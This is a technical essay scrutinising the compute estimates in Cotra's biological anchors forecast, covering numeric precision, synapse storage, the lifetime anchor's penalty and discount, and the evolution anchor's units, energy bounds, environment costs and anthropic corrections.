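Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a training run achieves only a fraction of the peak rate, called utilisation. Cotra assumed a utilisation of about one third, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, an analysis of the hardware side of the forecast. Carlsmith's brain estimates leave such losses out, so the forecast should subtract them from the compute supply. Otherwise it would overstate supply by a factor of three, or about 0.5 OOMs.

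One can infer the precision from Cotra's starting estimate for 2020, about 1e17 FLOP per dollar. At a third of its half-precision tensor-core rate, a V100 takes 40 minutes to perform 1e17 FLOP. A dollar for 40 minutes is $1.50 an hour, a plausible rental price at the time. At a third of its single-precision rate, the chip takes more than five hours, which implies about 19 cents an hour. A $10,000 chip used continuously for five years costs 23 cents an hour before electricity, so Cotra's estimate can't refer to single precision.

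The 2020 forecast also includes at least some later gains from low-precision arithmetic on the supply side. Cotra sketched how FLOP per dollar might rise 144-fold over about 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of three, and three economic effects, such as spreading development costs over longer production runs, would contribute a factor of two each. The largest factor, about six, would come from designing chips for deep learning, including low-precision arithmetic and faster links between chips.

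### How many bits a synapse stores

Half precision might still be more than a synapse needs. The best-known measurement is in *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity* (Bartol et al., 2015), which used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. The paper compared pairs of synapses that the same axon had formed on the same dendrite. The two synapses in a pair have had the same history of activity on both sides, so any difference in their size indicates how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.

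The paired synapses were very similar in size, even though sizes across the whole sample varied by a factor of about 60. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range contains 26 distinguishable sizes. The base-two logarithm of 26 is about 4.7, so a synapse could store about 4.7 bits.

Later measurements vary by region and method. *Long-Term Potentiation Expands Information Content of Hippocampal Dentate Gyrus Synapses* (Bromer et al., 2018) found 2.7 bits in a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, rising to 3.7 after stimulation that strengthens synapses. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat et al., 2024) used a different method on the original region and found 4.1 to 4.6 bits. All of these figures use synapse size as a proxy for strength and come from small samples of rat tissue.

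The 4.7-bit figure measures how much information a synapse stores, so multiplying it by the number of synaptic events does not give operations per second. A synapse holds its 4.7 bits however often spikes arrive. For 1e15 synapses, the measurement implies about 600 terabytes of storage, but it does not imply any particular number of FLOP/s. Storage can still matter a great deal. Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed for the synaptic weights in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

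The measurement can suggest how many bits a brain-like machine needs for each number. If 26 synapse sizes span a 60-fold range in equal ratios, each is about 17% larger than the one below it. In a common 8-bit floating-point format, neighbouring values are 6 to 12% apart. An 8-bit weight is therefore at least as finely graded as a synapse, and 32 bits are far more than the stored strength requires.

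Learning may need finer gradations than 4.7 bits allow. A training step usually changes a weight by much less than 6%, and if the program rounds the result to the nearest 8-bit value, the change disappears. Developers avoid this by keeping a second, more precise copy of each weight and adding the small changes to that copy. Synapses might do something similar with internal chemical states that don't show up in their size, in which case 4.7 bits would understate what they store.

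### Training with fewer bits

Experiments on artificial networks give more direct evidence about how much precision learning requires. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar and colleagues trained 465 language models at different bit-widths, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They found that a model with low-precision weights performs like a smaller model with high-precision weights. In their formula the effective number of parameters is

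N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where N is the actual number, P is the number of bits per weight and γ is a constant fitted to the data. The intermediate results of the calculation have similar factors. Each extra bit helps less than the one before, while Kumar and colleagues assumed that the cost of training rises in proportion to the number of bits. When they chose model size, data and precision together, the best precision was about 7 to 8 bits, more or less regardless of the budget. On this evidence, going from 16 bits to 8 is nearly free and going to 4 is a poor bargain.

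Much larger training runs support the 8-bit part. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained a 671-billion-parameter model using 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy calculation. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) with this method stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

The case against 4 bits has weakened. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format in which small blocks of numbers share a scale factor. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits. In 2026 NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model trained in this format on 25 trillion tokens.

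The near-identical test scores probably make the 4-bit model look better than it is. Its loss was about 1.5% higher than the 8-bit model's by the end of training. In the language-model scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, loss falls as roughly the 0.05 power of compute, so making up 1.5% would take about a third more compute. If 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 8-bit, a rough estimate of the useful speedup is therefore 1.5 times rather than two. Switching to 16-bit numbers for the last fifth or so of training reduced the gap in loss to about 0.5%.

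Bit-width and the chip's peak rate are not enough to work out how much training a FLOP delivers, because some 4-bit formats need more data than others. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model in a rival 4-bit format, it needed 36% more data to reach the same loss. NVIDIA also kept about 15% of the 12-billion-parameter model's main layers in 16 bits. If the other 85% run four times as fast as they would in 16 bits, and all layers involve equal work, the whole calculation runs 2.8 times as fast.

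### Hardware gain or algorithmic gain

Forecasters have to account for these gains, and the published price trends treat them differently. AI Impacts estimated that computation becomes ten times cheaper every 17 years in single precision, every ten years in half precision, and every five years for half-precision multiply-accumulates. It suggested that half precision might simply be catching up as designers gave it more of the chip. All types of circuit share the same space, so this source of progress ends once the favoured type takes up the whole chip.

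Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) separates the two effects. At a fixed precision, the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years. Moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores made them another ten times faster, equal to nearly eight years of progress at the fixed-precision rate. NVIDIA's H100, two generations after the V100, is also faster at lower precision. By Epoch AI's figures, it performs about 990 trillion operations a second in 16 bits and 1,980 trillion in 8.

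Other series exclude the effect of changing number formats. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* uses 32-bit rates for all 470 chips in its dataset. Our World in Data also charts 32-bit performance per dollar, but warns that AI training usually runs at lower precision. By contrast, "Huang's law", NVIDIA's claim of very fast progress in its own chips, mixes precisions from 16 bits down to 4. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises it for treating an operation on fewer bits as if it could do just as much.

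Extrapolating a trend that includes the change of format is risky because numbers can't get narrower than one bit. Going from 16 bits to one takes only four halvings. If each halving doubles the speed, the total gain is a factor of 16, or 1.2 OOMs, and training at one or two bits may never work well enough to achieve all of it. Some chips gain more than that from a halving (NVIDIA's Blackwell chips run 4-bit arithmetic at two to three times the 8-bit rate), but each gain still happens only once. Continuing AI Impacts' five-year trend for 20 years gives four OOMs, compared with 1.2 for the 17-year trend, and narrower numbers can't account for most of that difference.

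The other risk is counting the gain twice. Suppose a training run takes 100 days with 16-bit numbers. Switching to 8 bits doubles the chip's speed, but the model needs 5% more FLOP to reach the same performance. The run now takes 52.5 days, so the true gain is a factor of about 1.9.

| Where the forecaster puts the gain | FLOP per dollar | Algorithmic gain | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | × 2 | × 0.95 | × 1.9 |
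| Algorithms | × 1 | × 1.9 | × 1.9 |
| Both, by mistake | × 2 | × 1.9 | × 3.8 |

Whether this happens depends on how the forecaster measures algorithmic progress. Cotra seems to have avoided the problem by relying mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, which counted the FLOP needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Such a study counts an 8-bit FLOP the same as a 32-bit one, so faster arithmetic doesn't look like a better algorithm.

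Her section on algorithms, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, also mentions that software for a class of optimisation problems had become much faster, measured in seconds on fixed hardware. If a machine learning study measured progress in seconds or dollars, a program that switched to 8-bit numbers would appear to have a better algorithm. Combining that study with a price trend for 8-bit operations would count the switch twice. Each doubling counted twice adds 0.3 OOMs to the estimate of effective compute. A move from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores would add an error of about one OOM.

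### Which conventions cancel

In the table, "partly" means that the size of the remaining error depends on the hardware or on how much precision the task needs.

| Convention | Does it cancel? | Possible shift, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-accumulate counted as one or two, the same way for brains and chips | Yes | 0 |
| Multiply-accumulate counted as one for brains and two for chips | No | 0.3 |
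| One addition per event instead of a multiply-accumulate | Partly: both take the same space on a tensor core | 0 to 0.3 |
| Brain activity in bits, divided by 64 or by 16 | Partly: ordinary circuits speed up to match, tensor cores by more | 0 to 0.6 |
| V100 price per FLOP in 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic | Partly: fewer bits may mean less learning per FLOP | up to 0.9 |
| Peak speed used in place of achieved speed | No | 0.5 |
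| Stored bits treated as operations (4.7 per event) | No | 0.7 |
| Gain from lower precision counted as both hardware and algorithms | No | 0.3 per doubling |
| 40 or 100 FLOP per event instead of one | No: it is a claim about the brain | 1.6 to 2 |
| Updating synapses every millisecond instead of at each event | No: it is a claim about the brain | 3 to 4 |

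## The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is a brain estimate multiplied by a length of time, so a claim about the brain that doesn't cancel against the price of chips carries straight into it. Cotra assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from an infant to peak productivity:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

The choice of 32 years hardly matters. Counting from conception makes no real difference, and stopping at age 16 would lower the total by only 0.3 OOMs.

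DeepMind used about 1e23 FLOP in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II. The lifetime anchor is only ten times larger, at about 1e24 FLOP, which would cost about $10 million at Cotra's 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra doubted that 2020 methods could produce a transformative model so cheaply, so she added a penalty for machines learning less efficiently than people.

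### The three-OOM penalty

The penalty has a median of about three OOMs, which raises the requirement to 1e27 FLOP. Cotra called this choice somewhat arbitrary and gave it a spread of about five OOMs, with a long tail on the high side. If this is the right anchor, a thousand lifetimes' worth of computation has about an even chance of being enough, and otherwise the requirement could be many OOMs larger. Epoch AI's guide gives 1e27 without separating the penalty, so readers could easily mistake that figure for the computation in one lifetime.

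One reason for a penalty is how much data models already needed in 2020. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a human about 100 billion seconds, or 100 lifetimes, to read. Cotra estimated that OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, had 200 lifetimes of experience and that AlphaStar had 10,000. None of these systems was close to transformative, and Cotra saw no reason to expect better ones to need much less data.

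These ratios compare amounts of data, but the penalty applies to computation. GPT-3 used about 3e23 FLOP to train on its 100 lifetimes of text, roughly a third of what a brain performs in one lifetime at 1e15 FLOP/s. It needed so little computation because it was a much smaller network than a brain. The data gap therefore implies a large penalty only if a transformative model has to be much closer to the size of a brain.

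Cotra also explains why the penalty is three OOMs here when the brain-to-machine adjustment in the neural network anchors is only one. This is partly because model size enters the formula for those anchors twice, so a one-OOM adjustment adds nearly two OOMs of training computation. The lifetime anchor makes no assumption about model size, so its penalty has to cover the full increase in training computation.

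The rest of the answer is an analogy with manufacturing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically took 1 to 3 OOMs more energy to run and cost 3 to 5 OOMs more to make. Cotra thought that a brain's FLOP/s was like the energy needed to run an invention, and that the computation of a whole childhood was like the cost of making one. This supports a larger penalty for the lifetime anchor, but it is weak evidence for any particular number because training a model is not much like building a machine.

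Evolution may have given babies some innate grasp of faces, grammar, the edges of objects or simple physics. Researchers might have to work out by trial and error how to build the same knowledge into a model, or use extra computation to train the model to learn it.

The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, roughly a millionth of the 600 terabytes that the brain's synapses might store, which limits how much detailed knowledge a baby can inherit. A few megabytes could still matter a great deal if they specify a good learning rule. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the cortex is useless to an animal until it starts learning. If he is right, inherited knowledge in the cortex can't explain much of the gap.

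### Discounting what was already affordable

Up to this point, the lifetime total and the median with the penalty are both proportional to the brain estimate. Lowering that estimate from 1e15 to 1e14 FLOP/s lowers the total to 1e23 FLOP and the median to 1e26 FLOP. An estimate of 1e17 FLOP/s raises them to 1e26 and 1e29 FLOP.

Cotra then made a correction that weakens this link. Even with a median of 1e27 FLOP, the distribution gave a substantial probability to requirements below the computation AlphaStar had used. If so little were enough, Cotra reasoned, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already, or at least one with a massive economic impact. The correction has four steps:

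1. Set the probability of every requirement below 1e23 FLOP to zero.
2. Leave the probability of requirements above 1e27 FLOP as it is.
3. Between the two, keep a share equal to (log₁₀ R − 23) / 4, where R is the requirement in FLOP. This is a quarter at 1e24, half at 1e25 and three quarters at 1e26.
4. Scale up what remains so that it adds up to one again.

This removed about 30% of the probability and moved the median from 1e27 to about 1e28 FLOP.

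The evidence for the correction varies across the range. Training runs near 1e23 FLOP had happened, but AlphaStar learned only one game, so a probability of exactly zero is a bit strong. A run of 1e27 FLOP would have cost about $10 billion at 2020 prices, and nobody had tried anything like it. For the upper part of the range, the argument therefore assumes that companies judged well what was worth trying.

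A lower brain estimate shifts the whole distribution down, but the thresholds don't change because they are based on real computers and budgets. The correction therefore removes more of the distribution. The remainder lies mostly towards the upper end, so the median falls by less than the brain estimate did.

A bell curve in OOMs, centred on 1e27 with a standard deviation of three, roughly approximates Cotra's distribution. The correction removes 27% of the curve's probability and moves its median to 1e28, both close to Cotra's results. The last two columns of the table come from shifting this curve up and down, so they are approximate.

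| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | One lifetime, FLOP | Median with penalty | Median after discount | Probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 1e25 | 1e27 | 50% |
| 1e14 | 1e23 | 1e26 | 3e27 | 38% |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 1e27 | 1e28 | 27% |
| 1e16 | 1e25 | 1e28 | 5e28 | 18% |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 1e29 | 2.5e29 | 11% |

Lowering the central brain estimate tenfold reduces the final median by about half an OOM, and raising it tenfold adds about 0.65 OOMs. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain spans four OOMs, which changes the training requirement by about 2.4 OOMs. A curve with a standard deviation of five fits Cotra's results less well, since it puts the median at about 2e29 for the central brain estimate, but a tenfold change in the brain estimate still moves that median by about half an OOM.

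All this applies when a forecaster changes their beliefs about the brain. A forecaster who redefines the FLOP also has to convert the two thresholds, and the correction then removes the same share as before.

Cotra also counted the lost probability against the anchor as a whole when choosing its weight, because an anchor that assigned probability to something that didn't happen deserves less trust. She described this as almost a factor of two, although losing 30% is a factor of about 1.4. By the same logic, someone with a brain estimate of 1e14 FLOP/s should trust the anchor a little less than Cotra did. If the weight were proportional to the surviving share in the table, her 5% would become about 4% at 1e14 and between 3 and 4% at 1e13. Cotra set the weights by judgement, so no formula requires this change, and it is small compared with the disagreement over whether 5% was reasonable.

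### Is 5% too low?

Besides what companies had failed to do, Cotra gave the anchor a low weight mainly because it fits badly with how neural networks had scaled. With 1e27 FLOP, a model of the size she expected, running at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, could process about 100 lifetimes of experience. GPT-3 had trained on about that much data with 175 billion parameters, and Cotra expected a transformative model to have more than a thousand times as many parameters. On 2020 scaling trends, a model that large would need far more data, even if it got feedback in under a second.

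Cotra saw two ways around this. A much smaller model, running at perhaps 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, might be enough if it could learn from feedback within about ten seconds. That would require machines to be much more efficient than brains, which she thought quite unlikely. Alternatively, with two to five years of effort, researchers might find a way to train a large model on far less data than the trends implied, but she knew of no plausible way to do this.

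She also objected on economic grounds. If the anchor were right, a single affordable training run might increase the value AI adds from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions, with no intermediate stage. Technologies don't usually develop that way, and market prices in 2020 didn't suggest that investors expected AI to.

Byrnes made a case for taking the anchor more seriously in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He asked what would follow if human intelligence depends on an undiscovered learning algorithm that people could understand and that is fundamentally different from deep learning. He didn't fully believe this and offered no evidence for it in the post. But if it is true and researchers find the algorithm, most of Cotra's objections look much weaker.

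Neural network scaling trends would be weak evidence about a different kind of algorithm, and an algorithm that learns the way a brain does should need about as much data as a brain. Companies can't train a model with a method that doesn't exist, so their failure to do so is no evidence that the method would be expensive. Under Byrnes's assumptions, the discount for affordable levels therefore disappears and the elasticity goes back to one.

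Byrnes also thought that the manufacturing analogy counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into operations on a digital computer, and that conversion includes the inefficiency of doing the work in silicon. For example, at 5e9 FLOP per joule, a figure Byrnes took from supercomputers, 1e15 FLOP/s needs 200 kilowatts, against about 20 watts for a brain. Silicon is already four OOMs worse by this measure, so Byrnes saw no sense in adding another three because human inventions are generally worse than natural ones. A reader pointed out that the chips used for AI are about a thousand times as efficient as Byrnes had assumed, and he mostly accepted the correction. It shrinks the gap to about one OOM, but counting that gap twice would still be wrong.

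This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't affect the argument from data, because GPT-3 needed 100 lifetimes of text regardless of how much energy the chips used.

The size of the data gap depends on what counts as training. Another reader of Byrnes's post estimated that DeepMind's Atari-playing systems needed about three OOMs more data than people do, which matches Cotra's penalty. But that comparison leaves out everything the people had learned before they first saw the game. The lifetime anchor includes that earlier learning, so a fair comparison would include it too, and the gap could be a good deal smaller.

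Byrnes's best guess was that the penalty should be well below one, so a machine would need less than 1e24 FLOP. Carlsmith's estimate is roughly the computation needed to imitate neurons, and a programmer who understood what the neurons were doing could often get the same result more directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, some circuits of perhaps 30 neurons do little more than produce a regular rhythm, which a program can generate with a single sine function. The first versions of a brain-like algorithm would probably waste a lot of computation, so Byrnes meant his guess to apply only after a few years of improvement.

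If Byrnes is right, the number of FLOP in a synaptic event sets a rough upper limit on the compute requirement. His best guess at that number, given in the comments, was less than one, at least after adapting the algorithm to silicon. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer could run a human-level system.

Cotra and Byrnes disagree partly because they were answering different questions. Cotra's 5% applies to training with 2020 methods, plus a few years of ordinary effort. Byrnes was describing the compute needed after a breakthrough, and Cotra's framework counts breakthroughs separately, as algorithmic progress. One can consistently think that 1e24 FLOP was far too little in 2020 but would be more than enough for someone who knew the right algorithm.

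The remaining disagreement is about how likely such a breakthrough is, and how soon it might come compared with success by ordinary deep learning. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective from February 2026 found that no such paradigm shift had occurred and that the scaling laws had mostly held. This is some evidence against the idea that progress depended on finding a brain-like algorithm, but much weaker evidence about how much compute such an algorithm would need.

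The retrospective also found that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon network barely changes Cotra's forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. They would no longer cancel if someone accepted Byrnes's case and moved, say, 30% of the weight to the lifetime anchor. The low side of the distribution would grow without a matching increase on the high side, and the brain estimate would affect the forecast more through this anchor than it does at Cotra's 5%.

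## The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor counts the computation done over the whole history of animals with neurons, instead of during one human childhood. Natural selection produced human intelligence, so developers whose methods are about as efficient as natural selection should need about as much computation. Cotra expected developers to need less, and used the anchor as a pessimistic case.

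### Where 1e41 FLOP comes from

Cotra multiplied three numbers:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP

Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or 1.9e16 seconds, which Cotra rounded down to 1e16. She based the number of animals alive at any moment on nematodes, small worms with a present-day population of 1e20 to 1e22. The figure of 1e4 FLOP/s is for a nematode like *C. elegans*, which has about 7,500 synapses. Cotra didn't explain the conversion, but one event per synapse per second at one FLOP per event gives 7,500 FLOP/s, which rounds to 1e4.

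Cotra chose a worm because tiny animals seem to do about as much computing in total as large-brained ones. All living nematodes together perform about 1e25 FLOP/s, while seven billion humans, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, perform 7e24. But there were far fewer humans for most of our history, and the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same, so she inferred that the average ancestor was tiny.

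The 1e41 doesn't depend on the human brain figure, which appears only in this comparison. If the brain performs 1e17 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, today's humans would together perform about seventy times as many FLOP/s as the nematodes. The choice of a worm would still be reasonable, because humans have existed for a very small part of the 600 million years and their population used to be much smaller. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) put it below 1e7 before agriculture. That many people would perform at most 1e24 FLOP/s, a tenth of the nematodes' total.

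The anchor's elasticity is therefore zero for the human brain estimate and one for the worm estimate. Unlike the lifetime anchor, it does not change across Carlsmith's whole range for the brain. Changing the worm estimate changes the anchor by the same factor, because Cotra's correction for training runs that were already affordable removed less than 5% of this distribution.

A reason for changing the convention for human brains may not apply to worms. Lennie's energy budget for the cortex, for example, doesn't show how active a worm's synapses are. Sarpeshkar's argument is more general, since a synapse's response takes time in any animal. Applying his 40 FLOP per event to all synapses would raise the evolution anchor to 4e42 FLOP.

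### A worm that mostly doesn't fire

Counting impulses works poorly for *C. elegans*, because most of its neurons don't seem to use them. Their voltages rise and fall smoothly, in what are called graded potentials, and their synapses release more or less transmitter in response. The worm lacks the voltage-gated sodium channels that produce impulses in mammals. According to *Biophysical modeling of the whole-cell dynamics of C. elegans motor and interneurons*, researchers had so far observed and modelled true impulses only in the AWA and AVL neurons. *Reduced Ca2+ transient amplitudes may signify increased or decreased depolarization* also attributes the vast majority of the worm's neuronal communication to graded potentials.

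If a forecaster counted only impulses, the worm would perform almost no FLOP and the anchor's estimate would fall to almost nothing. The closest thing to a countable event at a graded synapse is probably the release of one packet of transmitter. The review *Synaptic Vesicle Endocytosis in Different Model Systems* gives a rate of one to two packets per second at each release site where the worm's motor neurons meet its muscles. A typical synapse there has one such site. At that rate, 7,500 synapses would release 7,500 to 15,000 packets per second, which happens to agree with Cotra's 1e4.

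The agreement is partly luck. The rate comes from nerve-muscle junctions during sporadic activity, and a single strong stimulus releases about 12 packets at each site. A packet may also be the wrong unit to count if the signal is a continuously changing voltage.

The alternative is to update every synapse at fixed time steps, and the case for doing so is better here than in the cortex. An event-driven program saves work by skipping the quiet intervals between impulses, but a graded synapse has no such intervals. At one FLOP per synapse per millisecond, the worm needs

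7,500 synapses × 1,000 updates per second = 7.5e6 FLOP/s

This is 750 times Cotra's figure. It raises the anchor by 2.9 orders of magnitude, to 7.5e43 FLOP, without changing the human brain estimate.

A program for the human brain can avoid most of this increase by using time steps only for the neurons, because synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one. The saving is smaller for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 25 connections per neuron (302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, according to *Biophysical modeling of C. elegans neurons*). Updating 302 neurons every millisecond takes about 300,000 operations per second, already 40 times as many as 7,500 events.

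| What the forecaster counts | Worm, FLOP/s | Evolution anchor, FLOP | Change in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets of transmitter, one FLOP each | about 1e4 | 1e41 | 0 |
| Each neuron every millisecond, one FLOP, plus packets | 3e5 | 3e42 | +1.5 |
| Each synapse every 10 milliseconds, one FLOP | 7.5e5 | 7.5e42 | +1.9 |
| Each synapse every millisecond, one FLOP | 7.5e6 | 7.5e43 | +2.9 |
| A Hodgkin–Huxley model of each neuron | 3.6e8 | 3.6e45 | +4.6 |

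A one-millisecond time step may be shorter than a worm simulation needs. Simulations of the cortex use steps of that length partly to capture the timing of impulses, and longer steps might be enough for a voltage that changes smoothly. The Hodgkin–Huxley row probably also overstates the requirement, as Carlsmith thought that model did for the human brain. Whichever unit is used, *C. elegans* is a living species standing in for ancestors that died out hundreds of millions of years ago, whose neurons nobody can record.

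### Counting neurons instead of synapses

Shulman and Bostrom made a similar calculation eight years before Cotra, starting from neurons. They multiplied 1e19 insects by the 1e5 neurons of a fruit fly, a per-insect count they considered conservatively high, to get 1e24 neurons. They then increased this tenfold to account for all other animals, for a total of 1e25.

They then asked how fast a computer would have to be to rerun a billion years of evolution in one year. Their answer was 1e31 to 1e44 FLOPS, where the S stands for "per second". Comparing these speeds with Cotra's total of 1e41 FLOP requires multiplying them by the 3e7 seconds in a year. Reading the upper figure as a total would understate the compute required by 7.5 OOMs.

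The range is wide because estimates of the computation needed to model each neuron vary. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, and Shulman and Bostrom allowed for models of whole groups of neurons that need 100 to 1,000 times less per neuron. A Hodgkin–Huxley model needs 1.2 million FLOP/s, and dividing each neuron into many compartments multiplies that by 1,000 to 10,000. The full range is therefore about 1 to 1e10 FLOP/s per neuron.

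These inputs give a low end of 1e34 FLOP/s, three OOMs above the 1e31 that Shulman and Bostrom printed. The higher number also fits better with their conclusion that a century of Moore's law would not be enough. At their rate of one OOM every 6.7 years, a century of growth from the fastest computer of the time, at 1e16 FLOP/s, would reach about 1e31 FLOP/s, which is roughly the printed figure but well short of 1e34.

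With the low end recalculated, the totals range from 3e41 to 3e51 FLOP. All of them assume the same number of neurons and the same length of time, so the difference of ten orders of magnitude comes entirely from the choice of neuron model.

The simple model, at 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, gives 3e44 FLOP, about 3.5 OOMs above Cotra's estimate. The unit accounts for less than half of this gap. Cotra's nematodes have about 3e23 neurons in total, so Shulman and Bostrom's larger neuron count accounts for 1.5 OOMs, and their longer period accounts for another 0.5. The remaining 1.5 OOMs come from the unit, because 1e4 FLOP/s per nematode, spread over 302 neurons, is only 33 FLOP/s per neuron.

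### Starting from sunlight

Ege Erdil estimated a bound on the total from the energy that reached the Earth, which doesn't require counting animals. The estimate uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The Earth receives about 4e24 joules a year, enough in theory for 1e47 erasures a year. Erdil then deducted about 11 OOMs, mainly because real systems are much less efficient than the limit, each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, and most of the energy did nothing for evolution. This left about 1e45 FLOP over a billion years.

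Ahuja and Schmidt's 2023 project, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human. They reasoned that a joule inside a person produces more computation than an average joule of sunlight, about half of which the Earth reflects or the atmosphere absorbs. Their upper bound is about 2e40 FLOP based on the energy the whole body consumes, or about 6e40 FLOP based on the brain's energy alone.

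Both bounds are within one order of magnitude of Cotra's 1e41, but that agreement depends on an estimate of the human brain's FLOP/s, which Cotra's calculation avoids. Ahuja and Schmidt converted energy to FLOP by dividing the brain's FLOP/s by its power or by the body's. Both bounds therefore have an elasticity of one with respect to the brain estimate. If the brain performs 1e16 FLOP/s rather than 1e15, both rise tenfold.

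The numbers are also hard to reproduce. A 20-watt brain at 1e15 FLOP/s gets 5e13 FLOP from each joule. Multiplying that by a billion years of the Earth's energy budget gives 2e47 FLOP. Erdil deducts two to three orders of magnitude for energy that evolution didn't use, which brings the total down to between 2e44 and 2e45. That is still at least 3,000 times the published 6e40, and the written report doesn't explain the difference. Ahuja and Schmidt posted the work as an unpolished draft and warned that the conversion might be fundamentally flawed. It seems best not to treat 6e40 as a real ceiling.

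### The cost of a world to evolve in

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP covers animals' neurons but leaves out the environment in which they evolved. Sempere thought the error could be many orders of magnitude but didn't know how many.

Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much compute two environments suggested by Sempere would need. Running the computer game Minecraft for the whole period would take about 5e27 FLOP. Simulating the Earth's atmosphere, on hardware with a peak speed of about 4e13 FLOP/s, would take 4e29 FLOP. Both are negligible compared with 1e41 FLOP.

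But a single copy of Minecraft would be a very limited environment for 1e21 worms. Giving each worm its own copy would take 5e48 FLOP, almost eight orders of magnitude more than simulating the neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt also cite a blogger's estimate for simulating the molecules of living things and their surroundings. The total is 1e60 FLOP if each atom takes one FLOP per second, a rate that is probably far too low.

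Shulman and Bostrom had already replied to the demand for realism by pointing out that AI programs often learn in very abstract settings. They thought an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would probably produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of nature, and that a good test of an organism's abilities might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime. Cotra, discussing long training runs more generally, expected environments to take substantially less compute to run than the models in them.

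These replies make it less likely that simulating the environment would take an enormous amount of compute, but they are hard to turn into a numerical estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying before they gave up. Part of the problem was that an estimate based on the smallest world a forecaster thinks might work no longer rests on what evolution did, so the anchor loses much of its appeal.

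The environment also affects how much the choice of unit matters, because the compute for simulating it is added to the compute for the neurons. If the two initially need the same amount, switching the worms to millisecond steps raises the total by 2.6 OOMs instead of 2.9. If every worm has its own copy of Minecraft, the switch makes almost no difference. In general, a small percentage change in the worm estimate changes the total by that percentage multiplied by the neurons' share of the total.

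### Lucky planets

Suppose only one planet in a million with early animals produces human-level intelligence. Anyone looking back at their own planet's history will still find that it succeeded. Evolution could therefore typically need far more computation to produce such intelligence than it used on Earth. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil pointed out that the correction factor is the reciprocal of the probability of success, and that it is very hard to put a lower limit on that probability.

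One reader replied that a million separate attempts are much less useful than a single computation a million times as long, so a one-in-a-million success shouldn't add a full six orders of magnitude. Erdil agreed that the full factor was too pessimistic, but in an infinite universe the number of attempts could be arbitrarily large, so even a weaker correction might have no limit.

The timing of evolution provides better evidence. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where several hard steps all happen in time, they tend to be spread out, with gaps about as long as the habitable time left at the end. Earth probably has hundreds of millions of habitable years left. The change from apes to humans took only a few million years, so it was probably not a hard step. The physicist Brandon Carter proved the spacing result in 1983 for steps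 of equal difficulty, and the economist Robin Hanson later used simulations to show that it roughly holds for steps of varied difficulty. Both assumed that each hard step has a constant chance of happening per unit of time.

Shulman and Bostrom added evidence from other species. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants are further examples. Evolution seems to have produced fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems several times, which makes it less likely that this step required extraordinary luck. Nervous systems may have arisen by luck, but Cotra's calculation starts after they appeared.

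Ahuja and Schmidt, following Erdil, estimate the correction at zero to six orders of magnitude. The correction could be zero if, as Erdil argued, the abilities that matter for general intelligence all evolved in the last ten million years.

### How wasteful was evolution?

The largest uncertainty, however, could lower the compute estimate. Natural selection wasn't directed at producing intelligence, and much of it acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer could easily avoid many of these inefficiencies, but they couldn't say whether this would reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 OOMs.

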